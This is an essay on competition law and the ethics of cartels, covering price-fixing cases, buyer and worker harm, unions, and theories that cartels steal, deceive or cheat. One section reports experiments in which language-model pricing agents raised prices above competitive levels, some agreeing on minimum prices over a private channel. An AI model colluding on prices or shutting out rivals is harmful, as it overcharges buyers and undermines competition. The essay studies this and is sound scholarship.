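Buyers complain that these firms took the money from them. A pickpocket's victim would not be satisfied to hear that the tax system can correct the distribution of income. This complaint is a better reason to treat a buyer's dollar differently from a shareholder's, but it assumes that buyers have a right to the lower price or to the competition that produces it. Adding up consumer and producer surplus cannot establish that right.

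Lina Khan criticised the consumer standard as too narrow in *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017), written before she led the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator. She argued that a focus on short-term prices misses the power a company can build while it keeps prices low, and that Congress also meant to protect people as workers, producers and citizens. Hovenkamp answers that such broad aims give courts little guidance and may leave customers paying more. If Khan is right, a loss to consumers is still a ground for complaint, but not the only one.

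### Which buyers count

Even a judge who cares only about consumers has to decide which consumers to prioritize. Consumer surplus is the most each buyer would pay minus the price, so it depends on how much money buyers have. If the price of a medicine rises from 20 to 60, a poor patient who could pay only 25 goes without it, but her loss is counted as 5 because that is all the surplus she would have had at the old price. A rich patient who would have paid 100 still gets the medicine, and his loss is counted as 40.

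A buyer who drops out because of the higher price is unlikely to get compensation. Courts usually calculate damages from the overcharge, which is the extra amount that people paid, and she paid nothing. Damages claims therefore tend to leave out the only buyers whose losses reduce total surplus.

Coordination also harms customers of firms that take no part in it. Suppose a third firm, acting independently, can supply ten units a day. The two coordinating firms now do best by charging 55, and the third can charge about the same. Its ten customers each pay 35 more than they would under competition, though their supplier has only followed the going price. Economists call this umbrella pricing, because the outside firm shelters under the cartel's high price.

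In *Kone* (2014), the EU Court of Justice considered whether a buyer can recover losses from a cartel after buying from a company outside the cartel. Several makers of lifts and escalators had run a cartel in Austria. A subsidiary of the Austrian railways had bought lifts from a company that was not a member, and claimed about 1.8 million euros from the cartel's members because their conduct had let its supplier charge more. Austrian law ruled out such claims on the ground that the supplier had set its price independently. The Court held that national law could not exclude them altogether. A buyer can recover if the cartel was liable to raise outsiders' prices in the circumstances and its members could not have ignored that.

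American federal law is stricter about buyers further down the chain. In *Illinois Brick* (1977), the State of Illinois accused makers of concrete blocks of fixing prices. The makers had sold the blocks to masonry contractors, who worked for the general contractors that built the state's buildings. The Supreme Court held that generally only the direct purchaser can claim damages under federal law. It feared that defendants would pay twice for one overcharge and that courts would struggle to trace how much of it each contractor had passed on. It also thought direct purchasers would sue more readily if they didn't have to share the damages. A shop that passes on the whole overcharge may therefore be able to recover it, while the shopper who paid it can't. Many states let indirect purchasers sue under state law.

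Where buyers make their purchases can matter too. In *Empagran* (2004), buyers in Ukraine, Australia, Ecuador and Panama sued over a worldwide vitamin cartel after buying vitamins outside the United States. The Supreme Court held that they could not sue under American antitrust law if their injury was independent of the cartel's effects in the United States. The Court wanted to avoid interfering with how other countries handle cartels.

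The American courts didn't have to deny that the excluded buyers had lost money. Their reasons for excluding them were the difficulty of calculating damages, the incentive to sue and respect for foreign governments. Those are sensible reasons to limit who has standing to sue in a particular court, but they don't show that a cartel wrongs a buyer in Chicago and not one in Quito.

### What pricing agents do in experiments

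Early experiments on whether AI agents raise the prices buyers pay used much simpler software. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studied Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different prices, keeps a running score for each, and gradually favours those that have done well. Pairs of these programs typically captured 70 to 90% of the extra profit a monopoly would have made. When the researchers made one program cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then slowly raised their prices again. But the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this behaviour.

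Language models need no such training, and companies including the airlines Delta and Virgin Atlantic have begun to use generative AI for pricing. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 manage competing firms for 300 rounds. In every round, each agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profit from up to 100 past rounds, along with notes it had written to itself. The agents could not exchange messages. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention cooperating or reveal that the competitor was also a machine.

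The researchers used two versions of the instructions and ran each 21 times. One version repeated that the agent should avoid anything that undermined profit. The other mentioned that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level. Prices were higher under the first version, and total profit was close to what a monopolist could earn. Some prices were above the monopoly price, which is bad for the firms as well as the buyers.

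The two products in this market differ slightly, so competition would not push prices down to cost. When a unit costs 1, the demand formula gives a competitive price of about 1.47 and a monopoly price of about 1.92. At the monopoly price, buyers would get less than half the surplus they would get under competition. The main result held when Fish and colleagues changed the market, paired different algorithms, and repeated the experiment with the newer GPT-5.2.

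The researchers also looked for the agents' reasons. Of 88,419 sentences in the agents' written plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. They then rewound the simulations, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and found that the agent set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that such a sentence affects what an agent charges, but weaker evidence that fear of price wars explains most of the high prices, since so few sentences mentioned them.

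Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight agents. Each agent paid the same wholesale cost and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed the channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

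The private messages are plain evidence of an agreement. The matching prices are harder to interpret, since competing firms with identical costs would also charge matching prices. The markup over cost is what matters, but Anthropic doesn't report it. The agents' shared model may also explain the matching, because in Anthropic's other experiments, agents built on the same model often made the same choice without needing to coordinate. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a piece of their project exactly the same name.

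Other simulations are consistent with Fish and colleagues' results. In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, Neves and Bussmann (2026) found that agents kept prices above the competitive level in both English and Portuguese, though the language affected the outcome. Evidence from real markets is scarcer. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites a finding that pricing software raised petrol stations' margins only where a station had a competitor. If the software had only helped stations predict demand, stations with no competitor should have gained too, so it more likely weakened competition.

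### High prices without threats

Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains that American law has tried for more than a century to keep prices fair by banning backroom deals. If AI agents raise prices without ever making a deal, it is an open question whether the buyers' loss alone could be enough to establish collusion.

Economists use "collusion" in both a broad and a narrow sense. Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion broadly, as happening whenever learning algorithms produce prices above the competitive level without anyone having designed them to. Joseph Harrington, an economist who studies cartels, uses a narrower definition that requires a scheme of rewards and punishments that gives firms a reason to keep prices high. Two agents that charge 60 and threaten to go back to 20 have such a scheme, even if they never exchange messages.

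Harrington's definition suggests forbidding algorithms that punish price cuts, but Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) proved in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that this would not be enough. In their model, the first seller uses a "no-regret" algorithm, which over time earns about as much as it would have by always charging the best single price. The second seller picks its prices at random with fixed odds and ignores the first seller, so it cannot punish anyone.

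If the second seller's odds favour high prices, the first seller's algorithm learns that it can win plenty of sales at prices well above cost. The second seller still makes sales whenever it draws the lower price, so both do well. In numerical tests, prices were about 74% of the monopoly level or more, even though the competitive price is close to zero. But when both sellers use certain common no-regret algorithms in the simplest version of the model, prices fall to the competitive level.

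Buyers in this model purchase the same amount whatever the price, so a high price causes no deadweight loss and no harm on a total welfare standard. Only someone who counts the buyers' interests separately can object, and even then it isn't obvious which seller to blame. The first seller may be using a kind of algorithm that other economists have proposed as a mark of competitive behaviour, and the second never reacts to its rival. The best case against the second seller is that it chose its odds because they worked well against the first seller's algorithm, but ordinary competitors also predict what their rivals will do and respond profitably.

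Two other models make it even harder to assign blame for high prices. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) models a market with no channel for explicit or implicit collusion and still finds that collusive prices recur. In *Learning to Charge More*, the settings that Q-learning programs happen to start with can lock them into high prices.

In *Competition Policy and Price Fixing* (2013), Kaplow says the law should target coordinated high pricing, whether or not the firms communicated. He argues that a rule based on communication catches the wrong firms, because firms that need to talk often find coordination difficult, while those that can keep prices high in silence may do buyers more harm.

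Donald Turner raised an older objection in *The Definition of Agreement Under the Sherman Act* (1962). A firm with few competitors can't help taking their likely responses into account when it sets a price. A court that ordered the firm to stop would be ordering it to behave irrationally, and it is unfair to punish people for something they cannot reasonably avoid.

Turner's objection is weaker for software, because a firm can choose its pricing agent and test it before using it. A firm that tries both of Fish and colleagues' instructions and keeps the one that produces higher prices has made a choice it could have avoided. But the other instruction also led to prices above the competitive level, so a firm could choose it in good faith and still overcharge its customers.

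Buyers lose just as much to a monopoly as to colluding firms, but a monopoly has nobody to collude with, so loss alone can't be the test for collusion. To blame two firms for coordinating, we must also identify something they did or failed to do, such as sharing information, choosing software because it avoids competition, or ignoring signs that it does.

### RealPage and the new rules on pricing software

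The largest American dispute over pricing software has involved RealPage, a company whose programs recommend rents to landlords. *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), the Department of Justice's complaint, begins, "Renters are entitled to the benefits of vigorous competition among landlords." It alleges that competing landlords agreed to give RealPage private data on signed leases and future vacancies, and that the software used this data to recommend rents to their rivals. RealPage told one landlord that competitors' data could reveal a chance to raise rent by $50 instead of $10.

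Higher rents are the harm in this complaint, but the alleged offence is an agreement to share information and align prices. The settlement that the government proposed in November 2025 likewise mainly restricts what data the software uses and how it works, and doesn't cap rents. RealPage would have to stop using competitors' private data to set rents, and could train its models on that data only if it was at least 12 months old, according to Mondaq. Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025) adds that its models could not cover an area smaller than a state and that it would pay no financial penalty. A critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters': Trump DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Case With RealPage* said the deal "gives a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy".

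Renters got money from a separate class action, in which a federal court gave final approval to settlements of about $360 million in the autumn of 2026, as Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The defendants who settled denied wrongdoing. According to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the class consists of people who paid rent directly to a landlord on a property licensed for the software between October 2018 and November 2025. If the software did raise rents, it may also have raised them in neighboring buildings where the landlord didn't use it. The settlements don't compensate tenants in those buildings, who are in the same position as the Austrian railways in *Kone*. Nor do they cover people who couldn't afford the rent and so never moved in.

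France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, has examined the supply of the agents themselves. Its *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had more than 84% of the world market for AI agents in May 2026. It also examines agents that shop on a consumer's behalf, which already recommend products in France but could not yet complete purchases there. The opinion is advice about a sector, so it doesn't rule on whether anyone has colluded. But with so few suppliers, competing shops may well rely on the same model, and a customer's own agent may run on it too.

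California has come closest to a rule for that situation. The California Legislature's *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (2025) defines a common pricing algorithm as any method used by two or more people that relies on competitors' data to influence a price. The data need not be private, so two shops whose agents run on the same language model and read each other's public prices could fall within the definition. But the law forbids using such an algorithm only as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or when someone coerces another person into adopting its recommended price. It also makes cases easier to start, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

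An earlier draft went much further. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the draft would have prohibited a firm from using a common pricing algorithm if the firm knew, or should have known, that another firm was using it for similar products. Two shops could have broken that rule without agreeing on anything or even raising their prices. Under the law that passed, the shops can read each other's prices and both charge 60, and customers will have a case only if they can show an agreement or coercion.

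## Suppliers, workers and competitors

Coordination can also push prices down, which hurts the sellers. In the late 1930s, sugar-beet farmers in northern California could sell to only three refiners. Beets are bulky and spoil quickly, so the farmers couldn't ship them far, and the refiners also controlled the supply of seed. Each refiner had based the price it paid for beets on its own earnings from sugar. Before the 1939 season, the three agreed to use their average earnings instead. American Crystal was the most efficient of the three, so its growers got less than they would have under the old method.

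Two of those growers sued for about $427,000 under the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Mandeville Island Farms, Inc. v. American Crystal Sugar Co.* (1948), let the case go ahead. It held that the Act covers "all who are made victims of the forbidden practices", not just consumers or any other single group. The Court said it made no difference that growers who sold to the other two refiners may have gained from the averaging.

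The case doesn't quite establish that harm to sellers is enough. Federal law applied only if the agreement affected trade between states, and the Court found this effect in the sale of sugar, where it expected the refiners to compete less. Justice Jackson objected in dissent that the growers had dropped their claim about the price of sugar. He also pointed out that the price of beets depended on the price of sugar, not the reverse. If he was right, the growers may have been the only ones harmed. They later won treble damages, or three times their loss (*American Crystal Sugar Co. v. Mandeville Island Farms*, Ninth Circuit, 1952).

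### Buyer power in numbers

In a hypothetical beet market, coordination between refiners can hurt growers without hurting people who buy sugar. Two refiners buy beets in one region and sell sugar nationally, in amounts too small to affect its price. A ton of beets is worth 80 to either refiner. The cheapest ton costs almost nothing to grow and each further ton costs slightly more, such that the number of tons farmers will sell equals the price. If the refiners compete, they bid the price up to 80. If they coordinate, they maximize their joint profit, (80 − price) × price, by paying 40. The growers' surplus is what they receive minus what the beets cost them to grow.

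| | Refiners compete | Refiners coordinate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per ton | 80 | 40 | −40 |
| Tons sold | 80 | 40 | −40 |
| Growers' surplus | 3,200 | 800 | −2,400 |
| Profit of both refiners | 0 | 1,600 | +1,600 |
| Total surplus | 3,200 | 2,400 | −800 |

The gains and losses are the same as in the market with two pricing agents, except that the growers lose instead of the buyers. Sugar buyers pay the same price as before, so a judge who counted only their losses would find nothing wrong.

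The low price of beets doesn't make sugar cheaper, because the refiners get that price by buying half as many beets, and so they make half as much sugar. If they supplied most of the country, sugar would become more expensive and consumers would lose as well. Defenders of the consumer standard can therefore say that it often protects suppliers indirectly. It doesn't protect them in this example, though, and a grower who has lost half the price of a crop would find it odd to have to base a complaint on harm to consumers.

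### Agreements not to hire

Workers sell their labour, so employers who agree on wages are doing what the refiners did. Employers can also hold wages down by agreeing not to recruit each other's staff (a no-poach agreement). *Antitrust in Labour Markets* (Aresu, Erharter and Renner-Loquenz, 2024) explains that these firms stop making higher offers to attract each other's workers and no longer need counteroffers to keep their own. The workers usually don't know about the agreement, so they can't ask for higher starting pay to make up for it.

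The European Commission punished a no-poach agreement for the first time in June 2025. Delivery Hero, a German food-delivery company, had bought a minority stake in its Spanish competitor Glovo in July 2018, and the contracts barred each company from hiring the other's key staff. That autumn, Glovo tried to poach a senior manager from Delivery Hero. In response, Delivery Hero proposed that neither company approach any of the other's employees, and Glovo agreed, according to Hengeler Mueller's *From Food Delivery under Full Scrutiny*. The companies also exchanged confidential information and later divided up national markets. The Commission fined them a total of 329 million euros for all three practices.

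The Commission treated the no-poach agreement as a restriction "by object", meaning one so likely to harm competition that an authority need not measure its effects. It therefore didn't have to show that any employee earned less, or that anyone paid more for a delivered meal. According to the European Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 2 June 2025* (2025), the agreement had no time limit and covered employees, including managers, but not the riders who deliver the food. A good explanation for the decision is that all employees, whatever they earn, can expect other employers to decide for themselves whether to make them an offer. The decision can't rest on a wish to help the poorest workers, because the agreement covered managers too.

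AI agents that recruit staff could produce the same result by tacit coordination. If two firms' agents each learned that approaching the other firm's staff led to retaliation, both might stop. The staff would then lose those job offers, even though there would be no agreement for an authority to find.

Some no-poach agreements may be defensible. In April 2020, Portugal's professional football clubs announced that they would not recruit players who ended their contracts because of the pandemic. In *CD Tondela and Others* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union called the agreement a manifest restriction of competition for players. But it also said that keeping teams stable so that the season could resume was a legitimate aim, and it left the Portuguese court to decide whether that aim justified the agreement. The public's interest in a proper football season may therefore count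 against the players' interest in moving.

### Shopping agents that pool demand

Consumers can also be in the refiners' position. Suppose a hundred shoppers each value a crate of vegetables at 80, and local growers have the same costs as the beet farmers. If the shoppers' AI agents buy separately, competition for the 80 available crates keeps the price at 80. If the agents pool their users' demand and refuse to pay more than 40, the growers sell 40 crates and their profit falls by 2,400, while consumer surplus rises from zero to 1,600. A judge who cared only about consumers would have to approve, although the arrangement halves the number of crates sold and costs the growers more than the shoppers gain.

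Pooling by buyers can instead raise total surplus when sellers already have too much power. The two firms that coordinate to charge 60 for a product that costs them 20 sell to 40 people. If the buyers' agents jointly hold out for a price of 40, 60 people buy the product. Consumer surplus rises from 800 to 1,800 and the firms' profit falls from 1,600 to 1,200, so total surplus rises by 600. The profit the firms lose came from coordinating against their customers.

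The law distinguishes purchasing groups from buyers' cartels mainly by how they deal with sellers. In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission says a purchasing group is less likely to be a cartel if it tells suppliers it negotiates for its members. Buyers who bargain separately form a cartel if they first agree on a price or tell each other what suppliers have offered.

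In one of the Commission's examples, five recycling firms that buy 12% of used mobile phones agree on a maximum price but negotiate individually with the people who collect the phones. Their agreement is a cartel despite their small share. In another, five steel manufacturers with 40% of purchases set up a joint company, which gets 20% off the price of iron ore. The Commission would not treat this as a cartel, but would have to examine its effects, including whether the manufacturers pass on the savings to their customers.

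The iron ore supplier knows it is facing a group and can bargain accordingly, while the phone collectors think they are comparing five independent offers. This helps to explain the difference between the two cases. The size of the loss doesn't, because the supplier could easily lose more than the collectors. But the vegetable growers would gain little from knowing that all their customers had joined forces, because they'd have nobody else to sell to. For open groups, the Commission therefore also considers market power, which it thinks is unlikely in most cases if the members have no more than 15% of the market in which they buy and of the market in which they sell.

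An app that tells sellers it is buying for 5,000 households and asks for a bulk discount is a buyers' club, provided the sellers have plenty of other customers. If the agents instead pose as unconnected shoppers while sharing the lowest price each seller has accepted, they are behaving like a cartel. The Commission wrote its guidelines for firms, not households, so it isn't certain how they would apply. But a few companies supply most AI agents, and one company's bargaining instructions could apply to the agents used by a large share of a small seller's customers. In the United States, the American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Provides Comprehensive Analysis of Competitor Collaborations to FTC and DOJ* urges the authorities to weigh purchasing groups' effects on suppliers as heavily as their effects on customers.

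### Why workers may bargain together

A trade union looks like a cartel of sellers. Its members could compete for jobs by accepting lower pay, but they agree not to, and employers and their customers may pay more as a result. American courts at first applied the Sherman Act to unions. In *Loewe v. Lawlor* (1908), the Supreme Court let a hat manufacturer sue over a union's boycott. Congress declared in the Clayton Act of 1914 that "the labor of a human being is not a commodity or article of commerce", and later laws strengthened unions' exemption. The European Court of Justice held in *Albany* (1999) that collective agreements between employers and workers fall outside the competition rules if they aim to improve working conditions.

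The most common justification for letting workers bargain together is that individual workers have little bargaining power. Someone who loses a job may be unable to pay the rent, while a large employer that loses one worker will hardly notice. The beet market shows how bargaining together can help. Suppose the refiners have agreed to pay 40, and the growers unite and demand 60. The refiners still make 20 on each ton, so they buy all 60 tons that the growers will produce at that price. This undoes part of the damage from the refiners' agreement, raising the growers' surplus from 800 to 1,800 and total surplus from 2,400 to 3,000.

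This argument has a limit, because the refiners would stop buying at any price above 80. A union might likewise push wages above what competing employers would pay, and the law doesn't require the union to prove that its employer was underpaying anyone. Unequal power is a good reason to let workers organise, but it doesn't justify every wage they win.

The exemption for unions also has democratic approval. People who pay more for goods made by union members can vote for politicians who would change the law, which gives them a reason to accept the higher prices that outsiders without a vote don't have. Congress also exempted American firms that form cartels for export, in the Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918, and it is hard to see why a buyer in Brazil should feel bound by that decision.

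One defense of unions is that they also benefit the people their members serve. Nurses who win higher pay, for example, may stay in their jobs longer and take better care of patients. This may well be true, but any cartel can claim that higher prices pay for better quality, so courts are understandably suspicious of this argument.

### The lawyers who boycotted the city

These three justifications came into conflict in Washington, D.C., in 1983. About a hundred self-employed lawyers handled most of the city's court-appointed defence work for poor people, and earned almost all their income from it. The city paid them $30 an hour in court and $20 out of court. The mayor sympathized with their request for a raise but said there was no money. The lawyers then agreed to stop taking new cases on 6 September, and about 90% of them did. Within ten days, leading figures in the local justice system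 thought the system was about to collapse. The city raised the rate to $35, which cost it an extra $4 million to $5 million a year, roughly as much as it had spent on these lawyers' fees in 1982.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against the lawyers' association. An administrative judge wanted to dismiss it because city officials thought the outcome was beneficial and "there was no harm done". The FTC disagreed, and in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) the U.S. Supreme Court also found that the boycott was illegal price-fixing. The Court was willing to assume that the old fees were unreasonably low, that poor defendants now had better lawyers, and that the fees would not have risen without the boycott. It still declined to consider the "social utility or political wisdom" of fixing prices.

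The lawyers had a fair argument about bargaining power. The city was the only customer for this kind of work and set the price, so they were in much the same position as the beet growers. The FTC answered that the city had to compete with other clients for lawyers' time, and that the old fees had attracted enough lawyers. That answer is reasonable for lawyers in general but weaker for these lawyers, who had few other clients.

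Poor defendants also had conflicting interests in the boycott. Later defendants may have had better lawyers because of it, but people arrested that September needed a lawyer at once, and the lawyers used that need to pressure the city.

The lawyers clearly lacked permission from Congress. The Court compared their boycott with one it had protected in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), in which black residents of Mississippi refused to buy from white merchants in order to win equal treatment. It said the residents had sought no special advantage for themselves, while the lawyers wanted higher fees. This distinguishes the lawyers from civil rights campaigners but not from a union, whose members also strike for higher pay. The lawyers differ from a union because labour law exempts employees, and the Court treated the lawyers as competing businesses.

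This makes employment status very important, though it may have little to do with how much power a worker has. European law is more flexible. Aresu and colleagues note that it treats some people who are self-employed on paper as employees if their situation is comparable to an employee's. In the United States, freelancers whose AI agents all agreed to refuse work below a certain rate would be in roughly the same position as the lawyers, however badly the work paid.

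The best explanation for the American cases is whether elected lawmakers had permitted the coordination, and unequal bargaining power is the best reason for them to permit it. On that view, the lawyers may have deserved an exemption they didn't have.

### When a competitor's loss counts

Competitors lose from almost every successful partnership, as the third baker did when the other two shared an oven. The leading American case is *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977). Brunswick, which made bowling equipment, took over bowling centres that had failed to pay for it. Rival centres sued because they would have gained customers if those centres had closed, and a jury put their loss at about $2.4 million. The Supreme Court ruled that they could not recover this money even if the takeovers were illegal, because they were complaining that competitors had stayed in business, and antitrust law is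 meant to preserve competition. A plaintiff has to show "antitrust injury", which is harm of the kind the law was meant to prevent, caused by whatever made the conduct unlawful.

A boycott can harm a competitor even when it has little effect on the public. Klor's was a small appliance shop in San Francisco, next door to a branch of the department-store chain Broadway-Hale. It alleged that the chain and several manufacturers and distributors had agreed not to supply it, or to supply it only on worse terms. The defendants pointed out that hundreds of other shops nearby sold the same appliances, and argued that the public had therefore lost nothing. In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale* (1959), the Supreme Court held that the shop could sue anyway, even though its closure might make little difference to the economy.

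Unlike the bowling centres, which wanted protection from a competitor, Klor's wanted a chance to compete. Any manufacturer could have decided on its own to stop supplying the shop, but Klor's could object to the manufacturers deciding together. Buyers have the same objection when firms fix prices.

Some joint refusals to deal are acceptable, however. Under the Commission's guidelines, buyers can generally agree to stop buying from suppliers with poor working conditions, but a purchasing group may not aim to drive a competitor out of the market where its members sell. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a purchasing cooperative had expelled a shop. The US Supreme Court declined to condemn such expulsions automatically and asked, among other things, whether the cooperative controlled something that shops needed to compete.

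AI agents that hire each other to do coding work could raise the same problem. Suppose most jobs go to a group of agents that deal only with one another, so a rival company's agent and a human freelancer get no work. The outsiders have no complaint, like the third baker, if each agent in the group has independently found the others more reliable. But if the agents have agreed to shut out anyone who charges less, the outsiders are in the same position as Klor's, even if the people who pay for the code never notice.

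Safety rules can make this harder to judge. Idowu and colleagues suggest that platforms punish agents for collusion by restricting whom they can deal with, suspending them, or banning them permanently. Excluding an agent that leaks its customers' data would be easy to defend if any agent could join by passing the same security check, but exclusion would be a boycott if members used it to keep out cheaper competitors.

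American firms have little official guidance on such arrangements. In December 2024 the DOJ and FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, as the law firm Wiley explains in *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidance should cover, and the FTC listed "conditional dealing with competitors" and algorithmic pricing among the possible topics.

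One way to tell a boycott from a set of separate choices is to offer the agents a better deal. If an outsider is just as reliable and charges less, an agent that serves its principal well should hire it. An agent that keeps refusing may be making a mistake, or it may be biased towards agents built on the same model. But if it hires the outsider whenever the rest of the group can't see, its other refusals are probably due to how the group would respond.

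## Whether a cartel wrongs anyone apart from the harm it does

Buyers, beet growers and the owner of Klor's all objected to firms deciding together what each should have decided alone. The size of their losses doesn't explain the objection. If deciding together is wrong apart from the harm it does, we should be able to say why and whom it wrongs.

Criminal lawyers have argued about this more than anyone, because prison seems too severe for conduct that is merely costly. By 2017 around 25 jurisdictions had made serious cartels a crime (Stephan, 2017, *An empirical evaluation of the normative justifications for cartel criminalisation*). Governments mostly defended this as deterrence, using reasoning like the following (Whelan, 2017, *Competition Law and Criminal Justice*). Suppose a cartel earns a firm an extra 10% of its annual turnover, lasts five years, and has a one in three chance of being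 successfully prosecuted. To cancel the expected gain, the fine must be 10% × 5 ÷ ⅓, or 150% of a year's turnover. By one estimate, only 18% of convicted firms could pay the fine that deterrence requires, so the state threatens their managers with prison instead.

Stephan reports that a study of Australian business people by Caron Beaton-Wells and Christine Parker found decisions to form a cartel to be far less simple than this calculation assumes. Their study also suggested that prison may deter less than its supporters think. Even if the calculation is right, it would justify imprisoning people for anything costly enough, whether or not they had wronged anyone. Stucke's *Morality and Antitrust* (2006) records that some people think antitrust offences are immoral, some think they are morally neutral, and some even think they are moral.

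Three unusual cartels in the market with two pricing agents help separate the possible wrongs from the harm. In the first, the firms tell every customer they have agreed to charge 60. In the second, they agree on 60 in secret, but an unexpected rival sells at 20 and they have to match it. In the third, they charge 60 and give the whole 1,600 to a children's hospital.

### Theft

In 1999 Joel Klein, then head of antitrust at the US Department of Justice, called price-fixing "theft by well dressed thieves". Taken literally, this means the extra 40 each customer pays belongs to the customer, and the firms take it without real consent.

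It is hard to show that the extra money a cartel charges belongs to the customer, because she pays it willingly for a product that the firms own and could have declined to sell. Mark White has attacked antitrust law in general on similar grounds. According to *Do Property Rights Justify Collusive Wealth Transfers?*, he thinks the state should interfere with self-interested choices only to protect other people's rights or to deal with wrongful harms such as fraud. Few people would say that a firm robs its customers when it raises its price on its own, although this also harms them.

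As Stephan describes it, Whelan's answer is that Europeans have endorsed free markets, which gives consumers a right to a competitive market. In *Ethics, Rights, and White's Antitrust Skepticism*, Long (2016) sketches a similar right and denies that property should be beyond the reach of democratic decisions. If voters can stop a landowner from damming a river, they can presumably stop two sellers from setting a joint price. But this makes price-fixing a violation of a right to competition rather than a theft of money. It also fits the case of the forty people who go without the product better than the theft account does, since the firms took nothing from them.

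If price-fixing is theft, announcing it doesn't excuse it, just as being open about a mugging doesn't excuse the mugger. A failed cartel is at most an attempted theft. Giving the money to a hospital doesn't excuse price-fixing either. Stephan makes this point about firms that fix prices to avoid bankruptcy, remarking that Robin Hood stole regardless of his good intentions.

Few people compare price-fixing to theft unprompted. *Survey of Public Attitudes to Price-Fixing and Cartel Enforcement in Britain* (Stephan 2007) reports a YouGov poll of 1,219 adults. When asked what price-fixing was comparable to, 7% named theft, 8% named fraud and 65% didn't know. In 2014 Stephan repeated the survey with 2,509 people in the UK, 2,648 in Germany, 2,521 in Italy and 2,913 in the United States, and asked directly about theft. Respondents who wanted to punish price-fixing were fairly evenly split between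 thinking theft more serious and thinking the two about equally serious.

### Deception

Whelan thinks deception fits cartels better. People deceive when they communicate a message, intend someone to believe something untrue, and succeed. A seller who blames a cartel price on rising costs clearly does this, unlike one who announces the cartel. Most cartels keep quiet, so it is hard to see what message they communicate.

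Whelan borrows an answer from two lawyers, Lever and Pike, who argue that customers assume they are dealing with ordinary competitors and that the cartel's members knowingly exploit this mistake by staying silent. A lower British court accepted the argument when the United States sought to extradite Ian Norris, a former head of the company Morgan Crucible. The House of Lords overruled that court in 2008, holding that a cartel was not a crime at common law without some aggravating feature such as misrepresentation or intimidation.

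Whether silence misleads customers depends on what they expect, which surveys can measure. *Survey of Public Attitudes to Price Fixing in the UK, Germany, Italy* (Stephan 2015) reports that in 2014 a clear majority in each country expected competing businesses to set their prices independently, with around two thirds expecting this in the three European countries and a smaller majority in the United States. Stephan had told respondents nothing about the law, and only 41% of the Americans knew that price-fixing was illegal, so they weren't simply repeating the law.

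This is good evidence that silent cartels mislead most customers. But about a third of Europeans don't expect companies to set prices independently, and they pay 60 like everybody else. If everyone in a country expected collusion, a silent cartel would deceive nobody there, but its customers would have no less reason to complain.

Secrecy still matters to people. Among respondents who wanted to punish price-fixing, 54% of Britons and 64% of Germans strongly agreed that it was objectionable because firms hide it from consumers. The evidence on whether people consider it dishonest is more mixed. In the 2007 survey, 63% called price-fixing dishonest and 21% said it wasn't. In 2015 a British jury took less than two hours to acquit two men who didn't dispute the facts of their cartel but denied acting dishonestly. Stephan, who advised one man's defence, says it is unclear whether the jury fully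 understood what the men were alleged to have done.

On the deception account, the announced cartel is innocent. The failed cartel still deceived its customers, though about something that made no difference to them, and the charitable cartel deceived its customers for a good cause.

### Cheating and subversion

Stuart Green, whose work on white-collar crime Whelan draws on, analyses cheating as breaking a fair and fairly enforced rule to gain an advantage over someone in the same cooperative, rule-bound activity. Price-fixing breaks a rule, but it isn't obvious whom the firms gain an unfair advantage over. A runner who cheats gains one over the other runners, whereas a cartel's honest rivals often benefit from it, like the independent third firm that could raise its price to about 55.

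MacCulloch (2020) describes cartels as cheating because they go against the legitimate expectations of market participants, including buyers. Match-fixing may be a closer comparison than a race. Two tennis players who fix a match cheat the spectators and anyone who bet on the result, though not each other. They have cheated even if the same player would have won anyway, or if they give their winnings away. If they announce beforehand that the match is only an exhibition, spectators can stay at home. But an announced cartel may still cheat buyers who need the product, because they can't choose to go without it.

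Wardhaugh's *A normative approach to the criminalisation of cartel activity* (2012) focuses on the market as an institution rather than on the claim that cartels rob consumers. Drawing on John Stuart Mill and John Rawls, he argues that people in a liberal society use the market to secure their own welfare, and that it helps to determine fairly who gets what. Cartel members undermine this institution by making an exception of themselves. Crowe and Jedlickova's *What's Wrong with Cartels?* (2017) similarly treats open markets as a solution to a social coordination problem, and cartels as undermining that solution.

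The obvious objection to Wardhaugh is that an institution as large as the market can survive a cartel in lift repairs. Many governments even exempt farming and exports from their cartel laws. A defender of Wardhaugh can reply that one forged banknote doesn't ruin a currency either, but the forger still does wrong by relying on everyone else's restraint while showing none. This reply also covers the announced and charitable cartels, as well as the failed one, since a forger does the same wrong even if nobody accepts his notes.

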